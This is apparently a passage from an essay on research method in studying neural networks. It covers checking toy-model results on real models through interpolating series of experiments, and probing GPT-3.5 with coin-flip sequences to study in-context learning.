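The analogy also supports checking toy results on real models, because a drug that works in mice still has to be tested in people. Some phenomena may not exist in the smaller system. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues for toy models in brain research but concedes that some phenomena emerge only at scale, such as the way deep visual networks represent edges, then shapes, then objects in successive layers.

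### Moving from the toy to the real model in steps

Ziming Liu acknowledges that a toy result may fail in a real model, or hold there for entirely different reasons. He proposes interpolation, which means building a series of experiments between the two. If the toy and the real model behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the series, and finding that point helps explain the difference.

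One of Liu's examples concerns an unexpected phenomenon in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced it with a simple network and two-dimensional data, but it wasn't clear that the mechanism was the same, and the measure that worked in the toy didn't work on the real model. Liu suggested keeping the complex network and reducing the data to one image per class. Researchers can therefore simplify the real system as well as make the toy more complex.

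Barkeshli and colleagues ran a series of this kind in their scaling experiments. Most of the change in the exponent for model size came at the first step, from a Markov chain of token pairs to text generated by a one-layer transformer.

A similar series could test the proposed link between flip-flop errors and hallucination:

1. Train the same small transformer on flip-flop strings written as sentences about Alice and the light.
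2. Replace Bob's fruit with passages of ordinary prose.
3. Replace the light with several facts, and ask about one of them at the end.
4. Train larger networks on the same material, then test existing language models on real documents.

The experimenter would also train a recurrent network at each step, because the original evidence that attention causes the errors comes from comparison with a recurrent network. If the recurrent network started making the same errors when ordinary prose was added, for example, attention would no longer be a good explanation for them.

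Changing one feature at a time can miss behaviours that appear only when two features are present together, such as a large network and varied data. An experimenter who enlarges the network first would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. Trying the same changes in a different order, or testing the important pairs together, would help catch this mistake.

### Giving binary sequences to deployed models

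Researchers can give toy data to an already trained language model as a prompt instead of training a small network on it. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which were then among the most capable available. The prompts contained coin flips, written as "Heads" and "Tails" and separated by commas.

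In some prompts the flips repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The researchers calculated how much probability the model gave to continuing the pattern for another six flips. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations fit the pattern. The model's continuations looked random after a short prompt, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern as the prompt got longer. When asked whether a sequence was random, GPT-3.5 also went abruptly from a confident yes to a confident no.

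Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp change as evidence that the model selects a single hypothesis about the sequence. They expect a model that averages over several hypotheses to change more gradually. But averaging can also produce a fairly sharp change. Suppose a predictor initially gives a one-in-a-million probability to the flips following a certain pattern and the remaining probability to a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern. Its probability is 6% after 16 matching flips, 51% after 20 and 94% after 24. A sudden jump at a single flip would be better evidence for selection than an S-shaped curve.

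An experimenter could also use prompts from a known source to identify which simple predictor a deployed model resembles. If the developer makes the model's token probabilities available, the experimenter could compare them with predictions from counting single symbols or pairs, averaging over many strings, as Edelman and colleagues did with small networks. This would test whether the large model shows the same behaviour as the toy, but it can't show which property of the training data is responsible, because the experimenter controls only the prompt.

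The words in the prompt may matter too. People tend to see long runs of heads or tails as less random than they are, and a model trained on human writing could have learned the same bias. If it produces too few long runs of "Heads" but not of an arbitrary symbol, the cause is probably its associations with coin flips. If it produces too few with any pair of symbols, it may have a more general tendency to alternate.
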